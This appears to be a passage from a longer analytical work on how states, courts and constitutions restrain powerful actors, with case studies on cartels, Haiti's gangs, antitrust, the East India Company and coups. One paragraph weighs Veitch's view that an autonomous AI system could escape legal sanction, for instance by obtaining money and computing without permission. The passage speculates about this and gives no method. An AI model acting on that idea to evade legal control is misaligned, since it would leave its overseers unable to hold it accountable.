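The Sinaloa Cartel is based in Culiacán, the capital of the Mexican state of Sinaloa. On the afternoon of 17 October 2019, soldiers and members of the National Guard surrounded a house there and detained Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the imprisoned cartel leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. The United States wanted him on drug charges. The team had 30 members, according to InSight Crime, and the government at first described the operation as a routine patrol. It later admitted that it had planned the operation and carried it out hastily. The first attack came while the troops were still waiting for a search warrant, according to Mexico News Daily's *Military admits poor planning, hasty actions led to Culiacán shootouts*.

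El Universal reported that more than 200 gunmen then converged on the neighbourhood from the mountains and from a town to the west, with .50-calibre machine guns mounted on armoured trucks. If every man counted equally, the contest formula (again with *m* = 2) would give the thirty about a 2 percent chance of winning.

Mexico's army was vastly stronger than the cartel, but it was elsewhere, and the cartel's gunmen kept its reinforcements out of the city. *The Battles After the Battle*, by Lettieri, Farfán-Méndez and Johnson, describes how they seized bridges, burned buses at intersections and held the strategic points. Meanwhile the cartel radioed for its own reinforcements from neighbouring towns, so the suspect had the kind of backup that a weak officer can normally rely on. More than 50 inmates also broke out of the local prison, and some stole cars to strengthen the roadblocks.

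The gunmen also made it more dangerous to keep holding Guzmán. They threw grenades and fired at a housing complex where soldiers' families lived, surrounded military bases in three other towns, and took nine military personnel captive. OCCRP's *Mexico* (2019) describes a video in which soldiers had Guzmán telephone his brothers to call off the attack, but it continued. After nearly four hours, the security cabinet ordered his release, following what El Universal describes as threats to the public and to relatives of the armed forces. The government first counted eight dead, and later accounts raised the number to 13.

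President Andrés Manuel López Obrador defended the decision, saying that capturing a criminal "cannot be worth more than people's lives". His defence secretary thought that greater firepower would have meant more deaths. This is almost exactly the losing case in Thompson's game. The government had identified, found and detained its man, but let him go because it judged that holding him would do more harm than releasing him. One could also say that the cartel deterred the state that day.

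Commentators disagreed about what would follow. In *Picking Up the Pieces after Mexico's Criminal Siege*, Ernst (2019) called the release a highly dangerous precedent because other groups would learn that they could blackmail the state. He thought impunity was the deeper problem. More than 95 percent of the roughly 150,000 killings and more than 40,000 disappearances in Mexico's drug war since late 2006 had gone unpunished. In the table above, a *p* of 0.05 requires a penalty of 170, and no Mexican court could impose a penalty that large.

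A year later, Lettieri and colleagues found little sign of a "Culiacán effect". Violence looked much the same, and security forces kept arresting cartel leaders. In one essay they argue that the day showed how selectively the organisation uses violence, since it had evidently been able to paralyse the city for some time but had seen no reason to.

### Culiacán, January 2023

Troops captured Guzmán on 5 January 2023. The state had spent six months on intelligence work, according to DW. The troops seized him around dawn in a thinly populated area north of Culiacán, whereas the 2019 raid had taken place around midday in a busy neighbourhood. The cartel again blocked roads all over the city. It also attacked the airport to stop the authorities flying him out, and hit a civilian airliner. But the army had expected this and had already put him on a helicopter to Mexico City, AP (2023) reported.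 Helicopter gunships attacked a convoy of 25 cartel vehicles, and cartel fire forced down two military aircraft.

Thirty people died: ten soldiers, one policeman and 19 suspected cartel members. That was more than twice as many as when the government failed to arrest Guzmán. But hardly any civilians were hurt this time, and the troops had taken him somewhere the gunmen couldn't reach before the fighting could force the government to choose whether to release him. The government was also willing to go further and had more to gain. US President Joe Biden was due to visit within days, and a former Mexican prosecutor called the capture a gift to him.

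So the state did have the greater strength in the end, once it chose the time and place. It is less clear whether it also recovered its power to deter. The editor of a Culiacán newspaper told AP that the cartel had used the years in between to arm and organise itself. The cartel then tried the same method again on a larger scale, as Ernst's warning would suggest. Two attempts to arrest one man are too little evidence to show whether his release in 2019 encouraged the cartel to do this.

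The operation incapacitated Guzmán himself, but an organisation that can replace its members is harder to incapacitate than a person. Mexico extradited Guzmán in September 2023, he pleaded guilty to four charges in July 2025, and he is awaiting sentence, with his next hearing set for 14 April 2027. Two of his brothers, who lead the same faction, remain free, according to La Razón's *Aplazan hasta abril de 2027 audiencia de Ovidio Guzmán en Estados Unidos* (2026).

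### Haiti, where the reinforcements didn't come

Mexico's government lost control of a city for an afternoon, but Haiti's has been without control of most of its capital for years. Gangs grew stronger after gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. That year they also took Martissant, a district on the main road from Port-au-Prince to the south, along with its police station. Lidovky.cz's *Tvrdý úder haitské policie* describes them burning houses there and then letting through only travellers who paid. In neighbouring Carrefour, gangs set fire to the police station in early December 2026. No officer had worked there for more than three years, according to a national police statement quoted in ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026).

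Police in Carrefour had no larger force outside the city to call on, so a gang that drove them out could expect to keep what it took, even though the gangs also fought one another. Krisla, whose gang controls Carrefour, runs what one expert quoted by ABC News calls a "very strong system of internal governance". This resembles the rule by rival strongmen that Hart expected where nobody can punish the strong. Nearly 1.5 million of Haiti's roughly 12 million people have fled their homes.

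Haiti has had to rely on other countries for reserve forces, and they have been slow to send them. The UN Security Council authorised a Kenyan-led police mission in October 2023. The mission helped the police regain access to some areas but had too little money and too few people, according to a UN account quoted in The Rio Times' *Haiti PM Meets Anti-Gang Force in Artibonite* (2026). In September 2025 the council voted to replace it with a Gang Suppression Force, planned at 5,550 members. By November 2026 the new force had about 2,200.

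Thompson's condition suggests why. A state that polices its own territory pays for enforcement, but it would also suffer if it did nothing. A foreign government that sends troops to Port-au-Prince also pays for enforcement, but most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on Haitians.

El Salvador expanded its involvement in Haiti after four of its personnel went missing in a gang attack in October 2026. President Nayib Bukele sent some 2,500 troops, more than the whole UN-authorised force. Haitian police then pushed into Martissant and said they had killed at least 54 suspected gang members in two days without any casualties of their own. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) cautions that nearly all such results are reported by the forces themselves.

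On 2 December Haitian and Salvadoran forces, with a private military company, attacked Carrefour from the sea. Bukele announced that they had taken a power station and the coastguard headquarters. Africanews' *Salvadoran forces in Haiti secure critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026) describes the headquarters as seized back from gang-controlled territory. But La Nación's *Bukele anuncia que sus fuerzas recuperaron un barrio de Haití* (2026) calls it the last enclave of state authority in Carrefour, reachable only by sea, so the troops may have relieved it rather than recaptured it. The army also said it had retaken the country's largest prison. According to La Nación, the intervention had made no lasting territorial gains before this.

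The offensive shows that the gangs could always have been beaten. They were stronger only than the force deployed against them, and in Carrefour the police station stood empty for three years. Keeping the district will require officers who stay after the helicopters leave, because residents deciding whether to give evidence against Krisla's men have to guess who will be there next year. The UN-authorised force has a mandate only until 31 March 2027, and Canal 12's *Haití promete restablecer el orden con apoyo de El Salvador* reports that most of the Salvadoran troops are not part of that force.

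## Antitrust: limiting a firm's power before and after it grows

Firms gain most of their power by selling more, buying rivals and signing contracts. Much of this is legal, and firms rarely use violence against their regulators. Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, limits firms' power in two ways. Merger control stops a firm from gaining power by buying other firms, while conduct orders and break-ups reduce the power of a firm that has misused it.

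The Sherman Act of 1890 allows an American firm to come to dominate a market by having the better product, but not by shutting out its rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Since 1976, firms planning a large merger have also had to notify the government and wait before completing it.

### Mergers

Merger control lets officials act before the firms combine. Delay at that stage hurts the firms more than the government, because lenders and employees won't wait indefinitely. In a monopoly case, delay favours the firm, which keeps earning money until the case ends.

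But officials have to predict what a merger will do. Facebook, now Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram, which had 13 employees, in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. No regulator opposed either purchase at the time, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust enforcers, sued to undo both.

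Such purchases can get through even when they harm customers overall. Suppose that each time a large firm buys a start-up, its customers save 20, but one start-up in twenty would have grown into a rival worth 1,000 to them. Twenty purchases then save customers 400 and cost them 1,000 on average. A regulator who must show that a particular merger will probably do harm would still lose all twenty cases, because each start-up has only a 5 percent chance of becoming such a rival. C. Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu argue in *Nascent Competitors* (2020) that enforcers should weigh how large the harm could be as well as how likely it is.

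Some firms buy rivals to shut them down. *Killer Acquisitions* (Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, 2021) found that drug companies were less likely to keep developing a drug they had bought if it would compete with one of their own. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the purchases studied were made to shut down a rival, and these clustered just below the size at which firms had to notify the government. The notification requirement also seems to deter other firms from merging with direct competitors. *Stealth Consolidation* (Thomas Wollmann, 2019) showed that after Congress exempted many smaller deals in 2001, mergers between direct competitors rose among the newly exempt deals.

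### The break-up of AT&T

In 1974 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. It owned 22 local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and an equipment maker, Western Electric. Anyone who wanted to sell long-distance calls needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers.

The Justice Department had already sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the two sides settled in 1956 without AT&T having to sell Western Electric. The Federal Communications Commission, AT&T's regulator, had told the department that it didn't think a sale was necessary. AT&T instead agreed to license its patents and stay out of other industries.

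AT&T's rivals supplied much of the information for the next attempt. MCI, a small long-distance company, sued in March 1974 with 22 complaints, and by 1980 AT&T faced 60 private antitrust suits, according to History of Computer Communications. The plaintiffs mostly complained that AT&T wouldn't connect competitors' lines, wouldn't let customers plug in other firms' equipment, and bought its own equipment from Western Electric.

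The Justice Department sued AT&T on 20 November 1974. The case then moved slowly, according to a list of court papers at the Online Archive of California. In February 1975 the first judge halted the exchange of evidence while the parties argued over whether his court had jurisdiction, which wasn't settled until the Supreme Court declined to hear AT&T's appeal in January 1977. Harold Greene took over the case in 1978, and the trial began in 1981, more than six years after the complaint.

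On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Its chairman, Charles Brown, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup* that the threat of endless appeals was one reason. Judge Harold Greene considered more than 600 public comments on the settlement, as he noted in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. He asked for changes and gave the company 15 days to accept them.

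Greene then had AT&T draw up a plan for its own break-up, for the Justice Department to approve, because government lawyers could not have worked out which switches, trucks and employees belonged with which company. AT&T filed the plan in December 1982, and Greene accepted it with modifications in August 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984). Greene (1983), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, lists MCI, state regulators and the United Church of Christ among the outsiders who took part in the review.

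On 1 January 1984 the 22 local companies became seven regional ones. American Heritage puts their assets at about $115 billion, three-quarters of AT&T's total. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 percent to about half by the mid-1990s, but local service remained a monopoly in most places. The economist Eli Noam argued in *The AT&T Settlement, Local Operating Companies* that the strict limits on what the local companies could do worked against the goal of increasing competition. The court kept enforcing such limits until February 1996.

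AT&T also escaped its 1956 restrictions, but it did not come out ahead, contrary to one consultant's view in 1982. SBC, which had started as one of the seven regional companies, bought its former parent in 2005. Thomas Kauper (2009), who had helped to bring the case, admitted that the government had no complete plan for telecommunications when it sued. The government could still see, without forecasting the industry's future, that one firm controlled every rival's access to customers.

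### Other attempts to cut firms down

Standard Oil refined most of America's oil and had used secret discounts from railways to undercut its competitors. The government sued in November 1906, the Supreme Court upheld the company's dissolution in May 1911, and by December it had split into 34 companies. Every shareholder received stock in all of them, so John D. Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of each and grew richer as the shares rose. The new companies mostly kept to their old territories at first.

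The US government sued Microsoft in May 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to suppress a rival web browser. A judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000. A year later the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but reversed the break-up, partly because the judge had held no hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters. It also said a break-up requires a significant causal connection between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly. Microsoft later settled the case by accepting rules on its behaviour.

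That test has since helped Google twice. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly with exclusive contracts. In September 2025 he banned such contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed (Verdict, *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*). The order took effect on 3 February 2026. In May Google still hadn't had to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms or which firms qualified as competitors (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta was still expressing concern about the delay (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

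The other Google case concerns AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for space on websites, and the software that websites use to sell that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized both markets, but in September 2026 she refused to order a sale of AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports that she instead required Google to open AdX to rival software on equal terms for six years, under a monitor with access to its source code. In mid-November the parties were still working on the final judgment, and Google planned to appeal, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

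The FTC lost its case against Meta on 18 November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly in social networking. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the D.C. Circuit will hear the Meta and Google search appeals in January 2027. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

| Case | Complaint | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
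| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Break-up complete, December 1911 | 5.0 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up complete, January 1984 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Court approved conduct rules, November 2002 | 4.5 |
| Google search | October 2020 | Conduct order took effect, February 2026; under appeal | 5.3 |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Judge chose conduct rules, September 2026; not yet in force | 3.6 |
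| Meta | December 2020 | FTC lost, November 2025; under appeal | 4.9 |

### Whether enforcement helped

Economists disagree about how much good antitrust enforcement has done. Robert Crandall reviewed a century of break-ups in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) and found little sign that they had lowered prices or raised output. He treated the AT&T break-up as the main exception, but thought an order to connect rivals on equal terms would have worked as well. In 2003 he and Clifford Winston made a similar criticism of merger enforcement. Jonathan Baker replied in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (2003) that they had given too little weight to deterrence, and pointed to the cartels and harmful mergers that appeared when enforcement lapsed.

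Later research on AT&T supports the break-up. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer (2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19 percent afterwards, mainly because of firms unconnected with AT&T. With two colleagues, they had earlier found that the 1956 settlement, which made AT&T license its patents, led other firms to invent more, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut them out. This is some evidence against Crandall's view that conduct rules would have been enough. It also suggests that the Google orders may not work well, because they leave Google in control of the markets it monopolized.

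John Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) collected studies of completed American mergers and found that prices had risen by about 7 percent on average, which suggests that regulators had been too lenient. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, objected that his sample was small and unrepresentative. Their objection is reasonable, since researchers tend to study the mergers they already suspect. Wollmann's evidence is more convincing because it compares deals that firms had to report with deals they didn't have to report.

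### How firms escape

The delays in the table are worth money to a firm. Suppose unlawful conduct earns it 10 a year, which it invests at 8 percent. After three years it has about 32, and after ten years about 145. A penalty imposed in the tenth year must therefore be about 145 to leave the firm no better off, and twice that if the firm expects an even chance of winning in court.

An order about future conduct does not take back any of the 145. Brinkema rejected a demand that Google pay half its net revenue from the two advertising products into a fund, though private plaintiffs can still sue for damages. In the search case, state governments similarly argue that without a ban on paying for default placement on phones, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying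 To Be Default*).

Delay can also change whether a court finds that a firm has a monopoly. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reports the FTC's argument that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020, not when the case reached trial. By the time of the trial, Meta could point to competition from TikTok and YouTube. If a market has become competitive, a break-up may no longer be worth the trouble, but the firm has kept everything it earned in the meantime.

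Firms know far more about their own business than courts do. AdX relies on infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and moving comparable systems has taken five to eight years. The government never found a suitable buyer. Brinkema called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky", and Google's engineers were best placed to judge how difficult it would be. Courts reduce this disadvantage by making firms hand over documents and by hiring experts. Even so, the Justice Department and Google each want to list the candidates for monitor and have the other side choose one, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*.

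A firm may also win over its regulator, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 and brings one firm $500 million, the firm will hire lobbyists and hardly any customer will write a letter. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise and often for their next job. Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao (2020) found that merging firms got gentler reviews if their local members of Congress sat on the committees that oversee antitrust. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people diagnose capture too readily, and a regulator who sides with a firm may simply agree with it. The regulator's advice in the 1956 AT&T settlement could reflect either capture or agreement.

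Officials sometimes avoid punishing a firm because they fear the consequences. In 1981 the US defence secretary urged the Justice Department to drop the AT&T case because the armed forces relied on the company's network. In 2012 the department chose not to prosecute the bank HSBC, through which the Sinaloa Cartel and others had laundered at least $881 million, and settled for $1.9 billion. British officials had warned that a prosecution might cause a financial crisis. This is another example of Thompson's losing case. The Sinaloa Cartel used force to get Guzmán freed in Culiacán, but HSBC avoided prosecution without using any. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that governments may likewise shield technology firms from antitrust action to serve a national interest.

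### Power that courts can rewrite

Despite these advantages, AT&T gave up most of its assets. It had over a million employees, while the Justice Department's antitrust division had a few hundred lawyers. But its managers would have gained little by refusing to hand over the local companies. Greene could have fined the company and jailed the managers for contempt. Banks would have stopped honouring the managers' signatures, and staff at the local companies would have taken orders from whoever had the legal right to pay them.

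A firm's power consists largely of property and contracts, which have value only because courts enforce them. Katharina Pistor's *The Code of Capital* (2019) makes the general argument, tracing private wealth to legal devices that states back. A firm's strength *S* in the contest formula therefore depends partly on the enforcer, and a firm can grow much richer than its regulator without becoming able to defy it.

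Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, uses this dependence to distinguish AI systems from the companies that make them. Companies are legal persons, and he thinks they escape accountability largely because the law already permits what they do. He argues that an autonomous AI system's power doesn't come from law at all, and that sanctions can't motivate it. His argument goes too far for systems that run on computers somebody owns and pays for, since a court can act against the owner. The argument is a better fit for a system that can get money and computers without anyone's permission.

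### The East India Company

The East India Company is the hardest historical case, because it had an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

In Bengal, the Company became stronger than the local ruler, the nawab, who was supposed to keep it in check. It traded there on privileges from the Mughal emperor. When the nawab Siraj ud-Daula seized the Company's base at Calcutta in 1756, it sent troops from Madras and conspired with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar. The Company defeated the nawab at the Battle of Plassey the next year, while Mir Jafar's men stood aside. After the Company won again in 1764, the emperor granted it the legal right to collect Bengal's taxes.

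It could not do the same in London. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, its trading monopoly needed periodic renewal by Parliament, and its officers hoped to retire there with their fortunes. Its army was months away by sea and consisted mostly of Indian soldiers. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and years of overgenerous dividends, the Company also ran short of money. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to take control:

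- **1773:** the Regulating Act set up a governor-general and council for Bengal, and the directors had to show ministers their correspondence on government and war.
- **1784:** a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal appointees, gained power over the Company's political and military decisions.
- **1813:** Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea.
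- **1833:** it ended the Company's remaining trade and left it to govern India on the Crown's behalf.
- **1858:** after a mutiny among the Company's Indian soldiers grew into a vast rebellion, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

This took 85 years, and the Company resisted with political influence rather than soldiers. Men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the House of Commons. In 1783 the Company helped defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament, though it also needed George III, who pressed the Lords to vote against the bill. The government had a financial reason to be lenient, since the Company had agreed in 1767 to pay it £400,000 a year.

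People in India gained much less from Parliament's control. The 1784 act condemned wars of conquest, but governors-general kept fighting them, and London often heard about a war only after it had begun. Ministers in this period had a large say in choosing the governors-general, so the government was partly responsible for the conquests.

When the Crown took over the Company's army, thousands of its European soldiers protested that nobody had asked for their consent or paid them a new enlistment bounty. The government let about 10,000 of them go home.

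## Constitutional checks: restraining the enforcer itself

Parliament could discipline the East India Company because it had authority over the people who ran it, but nobody had that authority over Parliament. A body strong enough to restrain everyone else can also seek power for itself, and its members have the same motives as the people they govern. The usual safeguard is a constitution, a set of rules about who may govern, for how long, and what they may not do. Hobbes thought no such rules could bind a sovereign.

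### Hobbes's regress

Suppose a constitution forbids the king to levy taxes without consent, and the king insists that his new harbour fee isn't a tax. Someone has to decide whether he is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes argues that every way of deciding leads to trouble. If each subject judges for himself, people will disagree and may end up fighting. If a court with limited powers decides, somebody else must judge whether the court has exceeded them, and somebody must judge that judge, without end. If the court's powers are unlimited, the court is the real sovereign, and the country still has an absolute ruler.

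Hobbes objected to dividing power for a similar reason. The power to make laws is of little use without the power to enforce them, and an army is of little use without taxes to pay for it. If different bodies hold these powers and disagree, the government stops working or civil war breaks out. This had recently happened in England, where the king and Parliament each claimed command of the militia in 1642 and were at war by August.

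The chapter *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a system like that of the United States may escape the regress if it is "determinately rule-governed". One reading is that the rules settle who has the final say on each question, and nobody has the final say on all of them. The US president has the final say on federal pardons, the Senate on whether to convict an impeached official, and the Supreme Court on whether a law is constitutional. But Congress and three-quarters of the states can overrule the Court by amending the Constitution.

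H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* that a limit on a legislature can be part of the rules that define what counts as a law, just as a will without witnesses isn't a valid will. The limit doesn't have to be an order from a superior. If the legislature ignores it, judges and officials can treat the result as void, so nobody has to punish the legislature.

Both replies assume that officials agree on the rules and act on them. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln let the army suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that only Congress could do this and ordered a general to produce a prisoner named John Merryman, but the general declined. Taney wrote that he had met a force too strong for him to overcome.

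James Madison, a leading designer of the US Constitution, had predicted something like this in a letter of 1788, quoted in *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011). He wrote that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, "no written prohibitions on earth" would stop them from suspending habeas corpus.

### Madison's design

Madison called limits that existed only on paper "parchment barriers". In *Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the new constitution, he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged "to control itself". He thought elections were the main way to make it do so, but he wanted other precautions too.

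Madison wanted to give officials a personal reason to defend their own office against the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch also needed some means of resisting, such as the president's veto. He thought the members of one branch should have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of another, so that nobody owed their position to the people they were supposed to check. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways. The state governments would also check the federal one.

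None of these bodies has to be stronger than the president. On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations. Nixon commanded the armed forces, while the Court had a small staff of marshals. But if he had defied the Court, he would have lost his remaining support in Congress, Congress could have removed him, and the armed forces would then have answered to Gerald Ford. He handed over the tapes, and he resigned sixteen days after the ruling. A president, like Hobbes's sovereign, is strong only because other people obey him, and a court ruling or a vote in Congress can lead them to obey someone else.

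According to Levinson, Madison never explained why officials would care about the power of their institution. Politicians mostly want to get policies passed, so a senator whose party holds the White House may prefer to help the president. Levinson thinks rivalry between the branches has failed to protect the separation of powers as Madison hoped it would.

Madison also didn't explain why powerful people would respect the arrangement of the branches if they would violate a bill of rights. Saying that courts will make them doesn't answer the question. Levinson quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Part of Levinson's answer is that people who disagree about almost everything may still prefer a settled way of resolving disputes to fighting over each one. Once a system is in place, replacing it is difficult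 and risky, even for those who would have chosen a different one.

### How a ruler divides his subjects

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and either respects both groups or abuses one of them, for example by seizing its property. Each group then decides whether to resist, at some loss to itself. The ruler backs down or falls only if both groups resist.

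The following numbers are illustrative and not Weingast's. Two groups, farmers and merchants, each have 10 if the ruler leaves them alone. He takes 6 from the merchants and gives 2 of it to the farmers. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the ruler loses power and the merchants get their property back.

| | Merchants give in | Merchants resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers give in** | Farmers 12, merchants 4 | Farmers 12, merchants 3 |
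| **Farmers resist** | Farmers 11, merchants 4 | Farmers 9, merchants 9 |

The farmers do better by giving in, whatever the merchants do. The merchants can see this, and since resisting alone would leave them worse off, they give in too. The ruler gets away with the theft, although the two groups together could have overthrown him. Next year he can rob the farmers and pay off the merchants.

The outcome can change if the groups expect to face the same choice every year. Suppose they have an understanding that both will resist if the ruler abuses either one. If one group fails to help, the understanding ends, and from then on the ruler picks a victim at random each year and bribes the other group. Staying home this year leaves the farmers 3 better off than helping would. In each later year they have an even chance of losing 6 or gaining 2, an average loss of 2, so after two such years they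 are worse off on average than if they had helped. If the ruler knows that they look that far ahead, he leaves both groups alone.

This is only one possible outcome. If each group expects the other to give in, both will keep giving in. They may also disagree about what counts as abuse, because a tax that ruins merchants can look fair to farmers. In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by publicly setting limits on the ruler in advance, so that when a ruler violates them, each group has reason to expect the other to resist.

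Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of town governments with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and some of James's officers deserted to William. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do, including keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A later king who wanted to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early, while both parties still had time to respond.

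The understanding fails when one group is fairly sure the ruler won't rob it. If the farmers expect him to rob them only one year in ten, they gain 1.2 a year on average from the arrangement and have no reason to defend the merchants. Permanent minorities are often in the merchants' position. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that the US constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery. Enslaved people had no part in the bargain. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics for powerful groups. One of their examples is the American protection of private property against government seizure, which covered property in slaves.

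A real country has more than two groups, and most people can't see how the ruler treats everyone else. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models a large population in which a minimum number must protest to remove the ruler, and each person observes only his own treatment. Without elections, nobody knows when others are ready to protest, and the ruler can keep everything for himself. A fixed election date solves this because, if the ruler cancels the vote, everyone finds out at the same time and knows that everyone else has too. If he holds it, the result combines what millions of people privately know about how well he has governed.

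Laboratory evidence supports this. In Cason and Mui's experiment, leaders tried over repeated rounds to exploit their subordinates by dividing them. Letting the subordinates communicate helped deter the leaders. Hume's usurper kept his subjects from assembling, evidently to prevent such communication.

### An army strong enough to defend the government

Citizens who resist usually have few weapons, so much depends on what the army does. An army strong enough to defeat the state's enemies can also overthrow its government. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes a ruler's apparent choice between building a strong army, which risks a coup (an illegal seizure of power by soldiers or other insiders), and keeping it weak, which risks losing to the enemy.

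They think the usual statement of the dilemma leaves something out, because a general who seizes power also takes over the war. In their model the ruler chooses a general and decides how large an army to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left then faces the outside threat. Holding supreme power is worth 1. A loyal general enjoys a smaller benefit, *b*, and a coup costs him *c*. Let *C* be the chance that the coup succeeds and *D* the chance that his army defeats the outside threat. He attempts the coup if

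*C* × *D* − *c* > *b* × *D*.

McMahon and Slantchev calculate *C* and *D* with a version of the contest formula used earlier, with *m* = 1. In the examples below, which are not theirs, the ruler's own guards have strength 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1.

| Army's strength | Outside threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Coup |
| 4 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
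| 8 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Coup |

The general with an army of 4 rebels when the outside threat is mild but stays loyal when it is grave, because the enemy would probably take the throne from him. If the ruler doubles the army to meet the grave threat, the general is again tempted to rebel. The ruler can still keep him loyal by treating him better. If *b* rose to 0.7, he would stay loyal in all three cases, though he would still rebel with an army of 8 and a threat of only 2.

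That combination arises when the ruler misjudges the danger. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how grave the threat is can always keep the general loyal, although sometimes only by leaving the army too weak for the enemy. Coups occur in their model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a serious war builds a large army, and if the general learns that the enemy is weak, he has the means to take over and little to fear afterwards. They cite in support two studies that found coups are less likely during wars and crises. This fits the model, but people also tend to rally behind a government at war, which would discourage plotters anyway.

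Many rulers also set up a second armed force to guard against the first. Erica De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts fail more often where such a force exists, but that creating one tends to provoke coup attempts.

The model treats the army as one person, so once the general decides, thousands of soldiers follow. Real plotters have to win over other units or keep them in barracks. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore hurry to the broadcasting station to announce that they have already won.

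### How often the checks fail

National constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009). The book finds that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, go into more detail and give more groups a stake. For democratic constitutions alone, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate a half-life of 16 years. If the risk were the same every year, about 4 percent of those remaining would fail annually, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach the age of 110.

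How long a constitution lasts is only a rough measure of how well it restrains a government. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 without a breakdown of order, while many dictators have ignored constitutions that remained formally in force.

Coups are a more direct measure. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Coups became rarer after the Cold War, but nine succeeded between August 2020 and August 2023: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. Long-established democracies hardly ever have them. In 2024, the elected president of South Korea, a democracy since 1987, tried to end constitutional government and came close to succeeding.

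### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition of anti-state activities. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to prevent any 151 of the 300 members from meeting and voting to end it.

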